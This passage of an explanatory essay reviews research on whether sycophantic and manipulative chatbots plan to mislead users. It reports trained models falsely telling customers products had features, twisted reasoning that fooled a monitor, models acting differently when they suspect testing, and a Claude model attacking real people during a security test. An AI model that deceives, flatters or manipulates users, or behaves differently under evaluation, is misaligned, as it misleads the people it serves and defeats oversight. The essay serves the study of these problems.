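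Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this in models that wrote out their reasoning during training as well. They trained a Llama 3 8B model on each of five tasks. One task rewarded complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded recommending risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. They gave each model written principles that required the opposite behavior. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to fit the rewarded answer. In one trace, the model argued that a racist essay would anger people and so help to combat racism.

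Howe and Carroll trained models towards either caution or risk, and both kinds produced written arguments for whatever had been rewarded, regardless of the merits of the choice. This suggests that the conclusion often came before the reasons, whereas in a plan the expected effects determine the choice. However, they ran each experiment once, on one small model, and the rewards came from another model or a fixed rule rather than from users.

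Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. A model's text could accurately record a biased process, or it could present careful arguments that didn't influence the answer. Both can mislead someone who reads the text to learn why the model flattered a user. In Howe and Carroll's study, a monitoring model as small as the trained one sometimes detected a violation from the answer alone, then approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A stronger monitor made that mistake on at most two of about 60 examples.

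Internal measurements also suggest that the outcome is often settled early. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an expert's suggestion that the answer was A. They trained probes, programs that predict something from a network's internal numbers, to detect when a hint would change the answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as another language model that read the finished reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes did better.

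The researchers had excluded reasoning that openly mentioned the hint, so the reasoning they kept left out something that had affected the answer. But an early prediction can be accurate even if the model has no plan. A model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway, and a probe might just detect that uncertainty.

### Sycophancy inside the network

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for sycophancy itself in the internal activity of two small models as the models gave in to a user's false claim or adopted a user's opinion. In both cases, simple probes separated sycophantic replies from others, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

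A probe trained on factual claims scored 0.91 on opinions in Google's Gemma but only 0.61 in Meta's Llama. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity along the directions that separated the two kinds of reply. This changed how often Llama adopted users' opinions by up to 59 percentage points, so these directions can influence behaviour as well as predict it. But the probes used recordings from the end of each reply, when the model had already given in or held firm, so they may partly have detected what the model had just written.

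Results from other models are less clear. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found a readable signal in several parts of the network, but using it to change behaviour worked only through a few components. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no direction that reliably controlled whether the models it tested gave in to pushback.

To test what causes models to agree with users' false beliefs, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found the 1,000 weights that most supported this agreement in each of two small models and set them to zero. Agreement fell, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Deleting the weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validation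 of users' personal judgements. Factual agreement therefore seems to depend partly on general mechanisms for using new information, but these can't explain why a model praises a bad café.

### Whether models register that they are misleading someone

A model could mislead a user because it no longer has the right answer, because it has the right answer but doesn't use it, or because it expects the user to believe something false. Only the last would involve planning to mislead. Some earlier work on internal mechanisms, summarised in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, suggests that sycophantic models represent the correct answer and then override it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviour, first recording a model's own answers to science questions and then collecting cases in which the model contradicted them to agree with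 a user.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied the effect of training chatbots for immediate user satisfaction. The chatbots helped customers choose products and had private information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the share of cases in which one model claimed it was present rose from 11.8 percent before training to 67.9 percent afterwards. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

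The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions to estimate what they took to be true. Training weakened the link between those estimates and what the models told customers much more than it damaged the estimates themselves. Liang and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, speech produced without regard for its truth. This differs from consistent lying, in which claims would still depend on the truth because they would reverse it.

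This fits a habit of giving good news, but it doesn't rule out a plan. A model that had worked out that good news always pleases customers would make the same claims. The multiple-choice questions also measured what the model could report in a separate prompt, not what it used while talking to a customer. There is fairly good evidence that models can retain the truth while misstating it, but much less that they represent the false belief a user will form or choose their words to produce it.

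### Different motives behind the same reply

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why behaviour in training, good or bad, reveals so little about motive. It treats an AI system as a collection of internal patterns, such as habits and goals. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce that pattern. Training could favour the behaviour of a system that pursues reward for its own sake, one with many situation-specific habits, or one with a long-term goal that reward happens to serve.

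Applied to the café, at least four motives could produce the same praise. They predict different behaviour when circumstances change:

| What drives the praise | The user's rating is already final | The model learns that this user rewards criticism |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of praising plans | Praise continues | Praise continues, unless training created a separate habit for such users |
| An aim of making the user feel good | Praise continues | Depends on whether criticism would cheer this user up |
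| An aim of getting a high rating | Praise loses its purpose | Criticism replaces praise |
| A distant goal that approval serves | Depends on what else the reply could affect | Criticism replaces praise |

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, stresses that systems that behave almost identically in training can act very differently once people use them. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them. A reader commenting on the original post asked what happens if selection continues after release. It does continue when a chatbot's maker keeps retraining it on users' reactions, and a motive that did badly in one round may then fade in the next.

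Selection leaves several motives possible, but some are easier to learn than others. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an aim of getting reward is plausible because it is simple and needs no extra steps of reasoning. A model with a distant goal has to work out that pleasing users now will serve that goal later. By the same reasoning, a habit is more plausible still, since it requires no thought about reward.

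Anthropic favours another explanation, in which a language model simulates a character, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Approval training might then change that character from a careful therapist into an indulgent or controlling one. The motives in Williams and colleagues' traces could belong to such a character without the network having any aim beyond writing what the character would write. But if the character chose its words to influence the user, it would still be planning in the sense that matters here. In *Persona selection model*, Anthropic is also unsure whether later training gives models goals of their own.

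### Rewards that arrive later

When the reward depends on a single reply, a model gains nothing by preparing the user for a later conversation. It can earn high reward through habits such as praising plans or encouraging users who seem dependent. Planning within a reply can still help, because a model that predicts how a particular user will react may choose better words than one that follows a general rule. But it helps little if the same few tactics work on most users.

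Rewards that depend on later events could favour planning more strongly. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on whether users return after a month. The best reply might depend on what a user has confided, whom else they talk to and how much they already trust the chatbot. A habit learned from other users would cover only some of these combinations. A capable model that could read months of conversation might do better by predicting how each user would respond. If it wrote out its reasoning during training, the reward could also reinforce reasoning that led to successful influence.

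Longer-term rewards are harder to learn from, however. When a user comes back after a month, hundreds of replies may have contributed, along with events in the user's life. Williams and colleagues had this difficulty with their ten-turn runs, which were unstable, but they expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve. A model that learned better from such rewards would not necessarily be planning. Krueger and colleagues' learners came to give up immediate reward for a later benefit without planning to, and a chatbot could come to make users more dependent in the same way.

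### Tests that models recognise

Tests for planning become harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. AI systems are also becoming harder to oversee in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models before release, argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight matters more than ever because developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

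A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's tools connected an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic didn't report how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

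A model that suspects it is being tested might give honest advice in the test and flatter users elsewhere, so finding no plan in a test is weak evidence that the model makes none with real users. Bad behaviour in a test is more informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in which another Claude model attacked real people during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

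Researchers could reduce the problem by testing planning in ordinary conversations, with the user's permission, and checking whether the results change when the model's internal activity shows no sign of suspicion. They could also repeat the tests on smaller models before and after approval training, although a small model may lack the planning ability that makes a larger one worrying.

### What "no planning agent" can claim

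For present systems, "no planning agent" can mean that planning isn't needed to explain the known cases of manipulation through approval. Habits tied to cues can explain why models target gameable users, and a general tendency to give good news can explain the false product claims. The traces from Williams and colleagues are the best evidence for planning so far, but their prompt practically required the model to give a motive.

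Chatbots can plan, since GPT-4 steered a user through two steps when told to, so "without intent" can't mean that they lack the ability. Outsiders also can't rule out plans in leading chatbots trained on months of user behaviour, because they have neither the training data nor a reliable way to determine those models' aims. The claim is better supported for small models trained on one or two turns, though even for these nobody appears to have published a test in which the user's approval is guaranteed in advance.

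A model trained only on ordinary ratings would refute the claim if it invented a new way to win approval by predicting its effect on the user. Suppose researchers tell the model that a café owner distrusts immediate praise but rates a chatbot highly after hearing one small criticism. A model that planned for approval might criticise the colour of the menus, praise everything else and not mention the rent. It should drop this tactic when the owner's rating of the chatbot is already final, but keep it when only an unrelated rating, such as one of a hotel, is final.

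Researchers would then look inside the network for its prediction of the owner's reaction. If changing that prediction changed the tactic to match, the prediction would be guiding the reply. Researchers would also need to compare the model with models trained the same way but on shuffled ratings, to check whether approval training had produced the aim. If the first model reliably used the tactic across situations that training had never covered, and the others did not, a collection of habits would no longer be a reasonable explanation.
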